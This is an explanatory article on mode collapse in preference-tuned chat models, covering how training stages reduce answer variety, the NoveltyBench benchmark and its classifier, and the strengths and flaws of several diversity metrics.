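# Mode collapse in preference-tuned language models and the measurement of novelty against quality

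## How chat models are trained and what mode collapse means

A language model shows mode collapse when its answers to an open-ended request concentrate on a few near-equivalent ones, although many others would be as good. This is easiest to see when someone asks a chat model the same question several times in separate conversations. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model from 2024, in *NOVELTYBENCH*, which introduced a benchmark for the variety of models' answers. Asked five times to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, GPT-4o suggested Silver Mist, Silvermist twice, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, it recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times. Asked to roll an imaginary twenty-sided die, it gave 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Five rolls of a fair die fall within so narrow a range only about 1% of the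 time.

Eight people at the authors' institution answered the same prompts and gave eight different names for the filly, including Oolong, Teazle and Greg, and eight different cars. Comparing one model with a group is a little unfair, since any one of those people would probably name the same car every time. But the comparison still matters because many people use the same popular chat model and so get their answers from a single source.

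### Response distributions, sampling and temperature

A language model computes probabilities. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software around the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step until the response ends. A whole response y to a prompt x therefore has a probability too, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

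p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The response distribution is the set of these probabilities for all possible responses to one prompt. There are too many possible responses to list, so researchers estimate the distribution by sampling, which means running the model on the same prompt many times and examining the responses. GPT-4o's five fillies are five samples from one response distribution.

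A setting called temperature, T, changes how the software samples tokens by raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the probabilities are unchanged. Below 1, the most likely tokens become more likely, and near 0 the software picks the top token every time, so the same prompt gives practically the same response. Above 1, the probabilities move closer together. Many services also use top-p (or nucleus) sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 0.9.

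Most commercial interfaces default to a temperature below 1 or to top-p sampling, and both reduce variety. Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which they regard as the best case for diversity. Toyota therefore recurs because the response distribution itself favors Toyota, not because the sampling settings reduced variety.

### From base model to chat model

Developers start with a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. For Olmo 3, a recent family of open models, that text was about 6 trillion tokens long (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026). This training rewards calibration. If a third of the texts that open in a certain way go on to mention rain, the best prediction gives rain a probability of one third. A base model's response distribution therefore tends to be broad.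 A base model is also a poor assistant, because a question in its training text might be followed by an answer, another question, or an advertisement.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example responses written by people or other models. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a much smaller and more selective body of text.

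The next stage is preference tuning. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a second network that scores the quality of a single response to a prompt. The chat model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards responses that score well. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, rebuilt this pipeline for summarisation, using about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries for SFT and about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries for the reward model.

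Reward models score responses imperfectly, and a chat model trained too hard to maximise those scores ends up producing strange text that scores well. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the response distribution moves away from that of a reference model, normally the one produced by SFT. A larger penalty coefficient, β, keeps the chat model closer to the reference model and leaves less room for training to raise the score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

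Current pipelines differ somewhat from those of 2023. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the main versions of Olmo 3 go through SFT, then DPO on 200,000 or more pairs, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from checks such as whether a mathematical answer is right. That last stage has no KL penalty. People now use "RLHF" loosely for a family of procedures, so blaming it for a loss of variety doesn't identify which procedure is responsible.

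### What counts as mode collapse

A mode is a peak of a distribution. A response distribution has collapsed when it concentrates on a few near-equivalent answers although many good ones exist. If a question has only one good answer, such as the capital of France, nearly all the probability should fall on it, and this is not collapse. A test for collapse also needs a rule for when answers are equivalent, such as NoveltyBench's "functional equivalence", because counting different strings would treat "Silver Mist" and "Silvermist" as two answers.

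The definition holds the prompt fixed. Zhang and colleagues find a lack of distributional diversity, which is variety among independent answers to the same prompt. They distinguish it from the variety a user gets by rewording the request or showing the model its earlier answers. A model can therefore have a collapsed response distribution and still be able to produce many different answers. GPT-4o, for example, could no doubt produce fifty names for a filly if someone asked for a list of fifty or kept asking for another.

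Sameness across prompts is one of several related phenomena with similar names. Kirk and colleagues measured it separately. They drew 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs to measure diversity per input, then took one output from each input to measure diversity across inputs. The two measures can differ. A model might always give the same answer to a given question but answer different questions differently, or it might vary its answers to each question but use the same phrases in all of them. Such repetition is common in poetry written by models. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected over 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models, on 248 subjects and in 15 forms. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other repeated wording was specific to one model family: the Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's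 hush", and the Gemma 3 models used "plea" in a quarter to a half of theirs, while no other model did so in more than 2%.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that asking several models often fails to give a user variety, because different models tend to give similar answers. This is separate from collapse within one model, since two models could each collapse on different answers. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries and compared the responses by their embeddings, numerical representations in which texts with similar meanings lie close together. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated prompts. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, both produced "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases.

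Researchers disagree about how much those similarity scores prove. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that responses to unrelated prompts are a poor baseline, because two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format regardless of their ideas. Among pairs of same-prompt responses that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs from the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remains. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues also found heavy concentration in their own data. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river, which means that most of the models favour the same image.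 However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

Model collapse, a separate problem from mode collapse, is the decline of models that train on text or images from earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the term prominent in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Generated data contain little of the rare material in the original data, so each generation learns from a slightly truncated sample. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes the result as forgetting the tails of the distribution. The usual remedy is to keep the human data. In the experiments of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), models degraded when each generation's output replaced the real data, but not when the output was added to it. Mode collapse, by contrast, can appear in a single round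 of tuning, even if people wrote every example.

### From image generators to chat models

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which dominated research on image generation for some years after 2014. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which tries to tell those images from real ones. In *Generative Adversarial Networks*, Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) warned of a "Helvetica scenario" in which the generator turns too many different random inputs into the same output. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) uses the present name and reports that complete mode collapse was rare in practice but partial collapse was common, for instance when a generator produced several pictures of the same dog from different angles.

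GAN researchers had a known target, which chat model researchers lack. The generator was supposed to reproduce the distribution of its training images, so a mode it never produced was an error. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz et al., 2016) used a dataset with exactly 1,000 modes, one for each combination of three handwritten digits, and counted how many combinations appeared in 25,600 generated samples. (The paper also calls mode collapse "model collapse", so the two terms have been confused since early on.) There is no complete list of good names for a filly to check a chat model's answers against, and preference tuning deliberately moves a model away from the distribution of its training text.

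*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus for the AI safety company Conjecture, brought the term into the discussion of chat models. Janus compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the instruction-following text-davinci-002. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, saying that there is no one answer, and often assigned more than 99% probability to each successive token. When Janus rewrote part of the reply and let the model continue, it frequently returned to its original closing sentence, in one case word for word. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, whereas text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

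Janus also tried the obvious remedy of raising the sampling temperature. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and 1.9 made the output incoherent before it had moved far from the template. Raising the temperature makes all unlikely tokens more likely, and most of them are nonsensical. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives 99% to one token, 0.9% to a sensible alternative, and the last 0.1% in equal shares to ten thousand nonsensical tokens. At T = 1.4, the top token still has about 88% and the alternative about 3%. At T = 2, the alternative has only about 2%, while the nonsensical tokens together have about 74%.

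The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF". Janus then learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and said so in a correction at the top of the post and in a separate *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Commenters on the update pointed to OpenAI's newly published description of the method, which was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The post's observations still held, but RLHF training of text-davinci-002 could not explain them. Some of those top-rated outputs may still have come from RLHF-trained models, in which case SFT would have copied the narrowness of those models.

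A later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no fixation on 97. On several prompts the base model was no more varied than the tuned ones. The replies were sceptical, and I think rightly so on one point

The post measured how widely the model spread its probability over the next token, but a model can vary its wording and still always reach the same outcome. One commenter recalled an OpenAI model whose stories all ended in a wedding party, whatever happened earlier. The same commenter found text-davinci-003's poetry far more monotonous than its predecessor's.

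Researchers could not settle the question with OpenAI's public models, because the models differed in both training method and training data, and outsiders could inspect neither. They had to train or obtain models whose history was known. Kirk and colleagues compared stages of tuning that started from the same base model, and found that outputs for the same prompt varied less after RLHF than after SFT alone. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) measured the diversity of next-token predictions separately from that of finished outputs, and reported that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, a more recent model, across 15 tasks. They could do this because its developers released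 the model at every stage, along with the training data. They found that the stage at which most of the variety disappeared depended on the data.

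## When two answers count as the same

NoveltyBench counts two answers to a prompt as the same if they are functionally equivalent. Zhang and colleagues define two answers as different if, and only if, someone who has already read one "would likely benefit from seeing the other". They deliberately ignore small differences in style, tone and length, which they consider of little use to the user. Functionally equivalent answers form an equivalence class, and distinct_k is the number of classes among k sampled answers. Zhang and colleagues applied the rule to pairs of answers by hand and then trained a classifier to reproduce their judgements.

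### Hard cases

Zhang and colleagues treat two stories with the same plot but different character names as equivalent. That seems right for someone who wants a story, since readers can change the names themselves. But when a user asks for a filly's name, the name is the whole answer, so "Oolong" and "Teazle" are different answers. Whether a difference is trivial therefore depends on the prompt, and a rule based only on the two texts will get one of these cases wrong.

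The definition fits die rolls less well. A user who asked for one roll and got 14 has no use for a second answer of 17. The benchmark includes the prompt because a good die should be unpredictable, which is a property of the whole response distribution and not of any pair of answers. Counting classes measures this only roughly. Ten rolls of a fair twenty-sided die show about eight different numbers on average, so a model that never repeated a number would score higher than a fair die on distinct_10 while being less random. The eight people who answered this prompt gave seven different numbers, but five of their eight rolls were 17 or higher, which happens with fair dice about 1% of the time.

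Suppose next that two answers both recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, one for its fuel economy and the other for its luggage space. The second answer adds nothing for someone who only wants to know which car to buy, but it might help a lot if they are deciding whether the RAV4 suits a family of five. The definition allows the answers to be treated as equivalent or different, although its emphasis on what the user gets from an answer suggests they are equivalent when the question is just which car is best.

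Two poems on the same theme are even harder to judge, because style and tone are much of what a poem offers. Two sonnets about autumn may both conclude that everything passes and still be worth reading separately. One approach is to judge each feature separately. In *GENIE* (2026), which proposes a measure of novelty for stories, annotators judged the similarity of features such as setting and point of view. Their agreement was moderately high for every feature and highest for point of view, which has few possible answers. Annotators agree less about broader impressions. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), they agreed substantially less about genre, tone and style than about quality.

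Whether a user "would benefit" depends on the user. A novelist collecting names gains from every new one, while a rider with one horse may stop at the first that sounds good. The definition refers to an unspecified typical user, and in practice the researchers who built the benchmark judged on that user's behalf when they labelled the pairs. They acknowledge that the benchmark does not establish how much variety users want, and that a consistent answer may be preferable for the car question.

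Sorting answers into classes also requires a relation that is symmetric and transitive, but a test based on whether the reader benefits from a second answer may be neither. Someone who has read a one-line recommendation may gain from a longer version that gives reasons, while someone who has read the longer version gains nothing from the short one. Similarly, each story in a series can differ only slightly from the one before it, yet the last can be quite different from the first.

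### Measures that need no imagined user

Most rival measures avoid these problems by computing variety from the texts alone. The oldest kind counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The count covers all the answers in a sample together. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, collected replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" Two of them, "Not much." and "It was pretty dull.", mean nearly the same but share no words, so the pair gets the maximum distinct-1 score of 1. "You rolled a 14" and "You rolled a 17" score only 0.63, although the number rolled is what matters. Scrambling the words of a sentence also creates new n-grams for any n above 1. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) argues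 that a reliable measure must not score scrambled text higher, since people do not regard it as more diverse.

Longer samples also repeat more n-grams by chance. A refinement called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for this:

EAD_n = U / [V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T)]

Here U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number of n-grams including repeats, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different items that T random draws from a vocabulary of size V would produce on average. The correction makes samples of different lengths easier to compare, but the measure still depends only on wording.

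Embeddings are an attempt to get at meaning. If e_i is the embedding of answer i, the mean embedding distance is

D = 1 − average of cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs of answers

A value near 0 means that the answers lie close together. "The best car of 2023 is the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid" and "The best car of 2023 is the Mazda CX-5" share a topic, a format and most of their words, so an embedding model will probably place them close together even though they recommend different cars. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues based their objection to the "artificial hivemind" on the same weakness.

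Averaging the distances between answers can also hide how many distinct answers a sample contains. Ten answers that form two groups of five, identical within each group and 0.9 apart between groups, have a mean distance of 0.5. Ten answers that all lie 0.5 from one another have the same mean, although the first sample contains two distinct answers and the second arguably contains ten. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on datasets in which they varied, one at a time, the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how far apart the categories lay. Mean pairwise distance is the most widely used measure, but several others beat it on all three properties, and one called graph entropy did best overall. Their datasets had 10,000 items each, however, so the ranking may not carry over to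 ten answers to one prompt.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, turns similarities into an effective number of dissimilar answers. Put the similarity of every pair of n answers in an n × n table K, with 1 for the similarity of each answer to itself, and let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of K/n. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and n, the number of answers, if every pair has similarity 0. A sample split evenly among four completely dissimilar answers scores twice as high as one split evenly between two. The mean distance between random draws rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 with the same change, and it levels off as more distinct answers are added.

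The user of the Vendi score chooses the similarity function, and errors in that function affect the score. Two answers with similarity s give eigenvalues of (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so if an embedding model gave "You rolled a 14" and "You rolled a 17" a similarity of 0.95, the pair would count as 1.12 answers. The score also depends on how common each answer is. Nine recommendations of a RAV4 and one of a completely dissimilar car give 1.38, where distinct_10 would be 2. Both figures are valid, but the Vendi score reflects what a user typically sees, while distinct_10 counts every answer that appeared at all. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) makes this choice explicit with a family of scores, some more sensitive to rare items and others to duplicates.

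Natural-language inference (NLI) offers a more logical approach. An NLI model takes two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, compared every pair of replies in both directions and added up the results:

NLI diversity = Σ score(i, j), with +1 for contradiction, 0 for neutral and −1 for entailment

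If one story says "The captain's name was Maria" and another says "The captain's name was Elena", the two sentences would probably count as a contradiction, and so as diversity, even when NoveltyBench would treat the stories as the same. "You won't believe what happened!" and "Why do you even care?" are very different replies to the question about the missed 20 minutes, but neither contradicts the other, so the pair most likely adds nothing to the measured diversity.

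Collision probability is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. If π(a) is the probability of answer a, then

C = Σ π(a)²

For a fair twenty-sided die, C is 1/20, and its inverse, 20, is again an effective number of answers. The difficulty is deciding when two answers coincide. Among the five names that GPT-4o suggested for the filly, only one of the ten possible pairs matches letter for letter. If "Silver Mist" and "Silvermist" count as one name, three pairs match, and the estimated effective number falls from 10 to about 3. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), which compares models' collision rates with those of human populations, also defines a version of C that replaces exact matches with the expected similarity of two answers. With cosine similarity, this is essentially one minus the mean embedding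 distance. If similarity is instead 1 for two answers in the same equivalence class and 0 otherwise, it is the probability that a second answer gives the user nothing new.

### Testing the measures against people

Tevet and Berant tested how well such measures track differences in meaning. In their content test, crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt, as different in content and structure as possible. The same workers then chose one of their responses and rephrased it five times, keeping the content the same. A good measure should score the varied sets above the rephrased ones. The test had 200 sets for each of three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word opening. Other people rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set.

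A second test used text from language models of the time, sampled at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. A measure did well if its scores rose with temperature. The table gives the rank correlations for both tests, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Measure | Content: stories | Content: replies | Content: openings | Temperature: stories | Temperature: replies | Temperature: openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
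| distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Counting n-grams worked best for detecting temperature and worst for detecting content. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes a model's phrasing. At a temperature of 0.25, their model ended a story about a burning house with "It was a fire" four times out of five. At 1.1 the endings were more varied, but they included "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." A researcher who checks a diversity measure only by raising the temperature may therefore choose one that rewards rewording and even nonsense.

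Human ratings can be flawed too, because writing quality can affect how people judge diversity. In pilot experiments, people gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written, so the final questionnaire had them rate the quality of one response first and then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. Even so, their diversity ratings of the Reddit replies correlated at only 0.63 with what the writers had intended.

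Stasaski and Hearst ran their NLI measure on the Reddit replies and got a correlation of 0.59 on the content test, or 0.62 when they weighted each verdict by the NLI model's confidence. When they counted neutral pairs as diverse too, the correlation fell to 0.24. The number of entailing pairs correlated more strongly with people's ratings of diversity (−0.65) than the number of contradictions did (0.46). This may be partly because the test's low-diversity sets consist entirely of paraphrases. The test contains no pairs like two recommendations of the same car for different reasons, which share a conclusion but are not paraphrases.

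The embedding models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the problem remained in 2025, when Zhang and colleagues compared three metrics with their own labels for NoveltyBench. BLEU and ROUGE, which score n-gram overlap, and BERTScore, which uses embeddings, all diverged from human judgement, so the team trained a classifier.

### When the measures disagree

The choice of measure can determine whether tuning appears to increase or reduce variety. For each of 500 writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 stories from the Olmo 3 base model and 16 from the fully tuned "Think" version, which reasons before it answers. After tuning, lexical variety, measured by EAD, more than tripled from 0.23 to 0.80, but semantic variety, measured by mean embedding distance, fell by well over half, from 0.54 to 0.20.

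Two further measures do little to resolve the disagreement. The Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective stories to about 2.6, but Karouzos and colleagues computed it from the same embeddings, and they warn that its agreement with the embedding distance is not independent confirmation. Their NLI score, where 1 means neutral and higher values mean net contradiction, barely fell, from 1.16 to 1.12. It compares sentences at the same position in each story, and the fourth sentences of two stories will seldom entail each other, even if the plots are alike. A steady score is therefore weak evidence that the plots stayed different.

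I'd give the fall in semantic diversity more weight than the rise in lexical diversity, because embeddings tracked content much better than n-grams did in Tevet and Berant's test. EAD also pools the n-grams of all 16 stories, so a base model that keeps repeating a phrase within one story gets a lower score, and part of the lexical rise may reflect cleaner prose. The semantic figures probably overstate the loss, though. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that irrelevant or incoherent responses can also differ greatly from the rest. An AI judge preferred the tuned model's stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so some of the base model's variety may have come from irrelevant or incoherent stories.

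*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* reports variety in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning side by side, which at least makes such conflicts visible. But even a full set of scores doesn't show which answers have disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues note that a model could keep a wide spread of answers on a contested question while dropping a whole point of view.

### Novelty within a sample and novelty to the world

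NoveltyBench counts an answer as novel if it differs from the earlier answers in the same sample. Ten stock names for a grey horse, such as Misty, Shadow and Storm, could score 10 out of 10 for distinct answers. A model that gave the same name every time would score 1, even if nobody had ever thought of that name before. The benchmark therefore measures what a user gains by asking again and does not measure how original the answers are.

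Chen and colleagues separate the two ideas with a pair of formulas. Let d be any measure of the difference between two responses, y and y′ two independent responses to a prompt, and R a set of reference responses from a baseline model:

diversity = average of d(y, y′)

novelty = average of the smallest d(y, r) over all r in R

The second formula compares each response with its nearest neighbour in the reference set, so a response counts as novel only if it is far from everything there. A model can therefore be diverse without being novel if its answers differ from each other but each is close to something in the reference set. If the reference set consists of model outputs, the formula measures only how far a response departs from what a model usually produces, and people may have had the same idea long ago.

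Judging whether an idea is new to the world means comparing it with everything people have already done, which is far harder to automate. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as judges of the novelty of research ideas. Some ideas came from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, chosen because reviewers clearly agreed on whether the work was original, and others came from a language model. Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs and shift its accuracy by over 50 percentage points. Letting the judges read related work or reason for longer helped little.

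Expert judgment is slow by comparison. A computer science professor spent about five hours on 30 pairs of ideas, or about ten minutes a pair, despite already knowing the field. Each pair had one idea from a highly rated paper and one from a model the researchers had deliberately chosen from behind the frontier. Without knowing which was which, the professor preferred the human idea every time and judged none of the generated ideas novel. Someone can decide whether two names for a filly are the same in a few seconds, given only the names and the question.

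## Sorting answers into classes with a trained classifier

In NoveltyBench, a trained classifier makes most of the judgments because there are far too many for people to make. A person can sort ten names for a filly into groups in about a minute, but Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts from each of 20 models, for a total of 220,000 answers.

The team hand-labelled 1,100 pairs of answers to train and test the classifier. Each pair came from two models answering the same prompt, and the label recorded whether the answers were functionally equivalent. The paper credits one of its authors, Susan Holm, with the labelling, so the classifier may largely have learned one person's sense of what a reader gains from a second answer. The team used 1,000 pairs to fine-tune deberta-v3-large, an open model that classifies text but doesn't generate it, and kept the other 100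 for testing. The classifier scores each pair, and a fixed cut-off determines whether that score counts as "equivalent" or "different".

### From pairs to classes

A benchmark needs groups, and the classifier only judges pairs. NoveltyBench's program gets from one to the other by taking the answers to a prompt one at a time. The first answer opens a class. For each later answer, the program draws one member at random from every existing class and runs the classifier on the new answer and that member. The new answer joins the first class that yields a match. If no class does, it opens a new one. After k answers, the score is the number of classes:

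distinct_k = |{c₁, c₂, …, c_k}|

Here c_i is the class of the i-th answer, and the bars denote the number of different classes in the list. NoveltyBench uses k = 10, so a prompt's score runs from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the average over prompts. The NoveltyBench website lists this figure as the "number of partitions", where a "partition" is a single class.

GPT-4o's five names for the filly were Silver Mist, Silvermist, Silvermist, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. If the classifier ignores the missing space, the first three names form one class. Luna Cascade doesn't match them, so it starts a second class. The program then compares Luna Mist with Luna Cascade and with a randomly chosen name from the first class. distinct_5 is 3 if the classifier labels both pairs different, and 2 if it labels either pair equivalent.

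This procedure would always give the same count if the classifier's matches were transitive, meaning that whenever it matched A with B and B with C, it also matched A with C. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the classifier learned from separate pairs and judges each pair independently. For example, if answer A recommends a RAV4, B recommends either a RAV4 or a Honda CR-V, and C recommends a CR-V, the classifier might match B with both A and C but not match A with C.

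If the answers arrive in the order A, C, B, then A and C open separate classes, B joins A's class, and the count is 2. If they arrive in the order A, B, C, then B joins A's class, and the program draws either A or B to compare with C. The count is 2 if it draws A and 1 if it draws B. The same three answers can therefore score 1 or 2, and the average over all six orders is about 1.7.

### How accurate the classifier is

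Zhang and colleagues report two different accuracies for the classifier on 100 pairs, 79% in the main text and 71.0% in an appendix. Both come with an F1 score of 0.811. F1 is a measure that ignores correct rejections:

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + errors)

TP is the number of pairs that the classifier correctly placed in the category of interest, here presumably "equivalent". An accuracy of 79% on 100 pairs means 21 errors, and a TP of 45 then gives an F1 of 90/111, or 0.811. An accuracy of 71% means 29 errors, and no whole-number TP gives an F1 of 0.811, since 62 gives 0.810 and 63 gives 0.813. So 79% is probably right and 71.0% is probably an error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports 79% for the original classifier, but its team included NoveltyBench's lead author, so this may not be independent confirmation.

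The test had only 100 pairs, so with 79 correct, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 70% to 86%. According to the appendix, the team chose the cut-off after comparing methods on a validation set of 100 pairs. Training used all but 100 of the labelled pairs, so the validation pairs were presumably also the test pairs. A cut-off fitted to the test pairs will perform slightly better on them than on new ones.

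The classifier's area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the cut-off, was 0.81. Given one equivalent pair and one non-equivalent pair picked at random, the classifier ranks them correctly 81% of the time. Versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini that the team fine-tuned on the same 1,000 pairs did clearly worse.

The UK government's version of the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, written for its Inspect evaluation software, uses a cut-off of 0.102, taken from the original implementation. According to the documentation, a higher cut-off requires two answers to differ more to count as different, so raising it should lower distinct_k. Users can change the cut-off, and two scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same one.

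In December 2025, a run of this version on GPT-4o mini gave an average distinct_10 of 2.62, compared with 2.65 in the original paper. Chance and the order of answers can change the count for a single prompt, but these effects evidently almost cancel out over 1,100 prompts. Both runs used the same kind of classifier, so their agreement is not evidence that it sorts answers correctly.

### What errors do to the count

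Placing one answer in a class can take several pairwise comparisons, so 79% accuracy on pairs does not mean that distinct_10 is 79% accurate. To illustrate the effect with a simple hypothetical model, suppose that the classifier is wrong 20% of the time in each direction and that its errors are independent.

Suppose first that a model gives ten identical answers, which should score 1. While there is only one class, each new answer wrongly opens a second with probability 0.2. Once there are two classes, a new answer opens a third only if the classifier wrongly rejects both matches, with probability 0.2², or 0.04. After ten answers, the expected score is about 2.0, and the chance of the correct score of 1 is only 13%.

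If all ten answers are different, a new answer must pass m comparisons without a false match when m classes exist, which happens with probability 0.8^m. This is 0.8 for the second answer but 0.33 once there are five classes. The expected score is about 5.5 out of 10, and a score of 10 would occur about once in 23,000 attempts. The same error rate therefore adds one class to the most repetitive sample and removes four or five from the most varied one, because the classifier has many more chances to find a false match in a varied sample.

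Under these assumptions, every model's average would fall between 2.0 and 5.5. But Zhang and colleagues report averages of 1.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6.74 for Llama 3.2 1B, so the classifier's real errors do not follow this pattern. When a model repeats itself, it often does so almost word for word, and the classifier probably classifies nearly all such pairs correctly. It probably also does well on answers that have nothing in common, and makes most of its mistakes on prompts where the answers are hard to tell apart.

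If so, the scores are more trustworthy than the example suggests for very repetitive and very varied models, and less trustworthy for those in between. Errors may still pull high scores down and low ones up, but nobody can work out the size of this bias from a single accuracy figure.

The maximum also differs between prompts, even with a perfect classifier. The earlier figure of about eight different numbers in ten rolls of a fair twenty-sided die comes from

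20 · (1 − 0.95¹⁰) = 8.0

The same calculation for a six-sided die gives only 5.0. A request for a filly's name has no such limit, since there are far more than ten good names. The benchmark average includes both kinds of prompt, so a model that answered every prompt ideally would score somewhat less than 10.

### Tests by other researchers

Zhang and colleagues tested the classifier on pairs they had labelled themselves. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) compared it with the judgement of outsiders. They collected 105 pairs of GPT-4o's answers, 15 for each of seven kinds of task, and had 11 people mark each pair as the same or meaningfully different. They then correlated several measures with the majority verdict. One of the measures used GPT-4o itself as a judge, with instructions on what counts as a difference for each kind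 of task. For creative writing, the instructions named elements such as plot, genre and setting.

| Kind of task | NoveltyBench classifier | Embedding distance | GPT-4o with task instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| One correct answer | 0.37 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Several correct answers | 0.13 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Random choice | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Practical problem or design | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
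| Encyclopedia question | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Creative writing | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Advice or opinion | 0.51 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The classifier's poor performance on questions with one correct answer is unsurprising, since NoveltyBench excludes them. The 0.13 for questions with several correct answers, such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country", is more worrying because Jain and colleagues took these questions from NoveltyBench itself, and people found them the easiest to judge, agreeing 99% of the time. Answers to such questions tend to share a sentence pattern and differ only in a name, and the classifier may give the shared wording too much weight.

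With only 15 pairs in each row, though, two or three verdicts could change a correlation considerably. The comparison also favours the judge with instructions, because Jain and colleagues told it which kind of task each prompt was. They had also generated some of the answers using the same descriptions of what should vary. On creative writing and encyclopedia questions, that judge did slightly worse than plain embedding distance.

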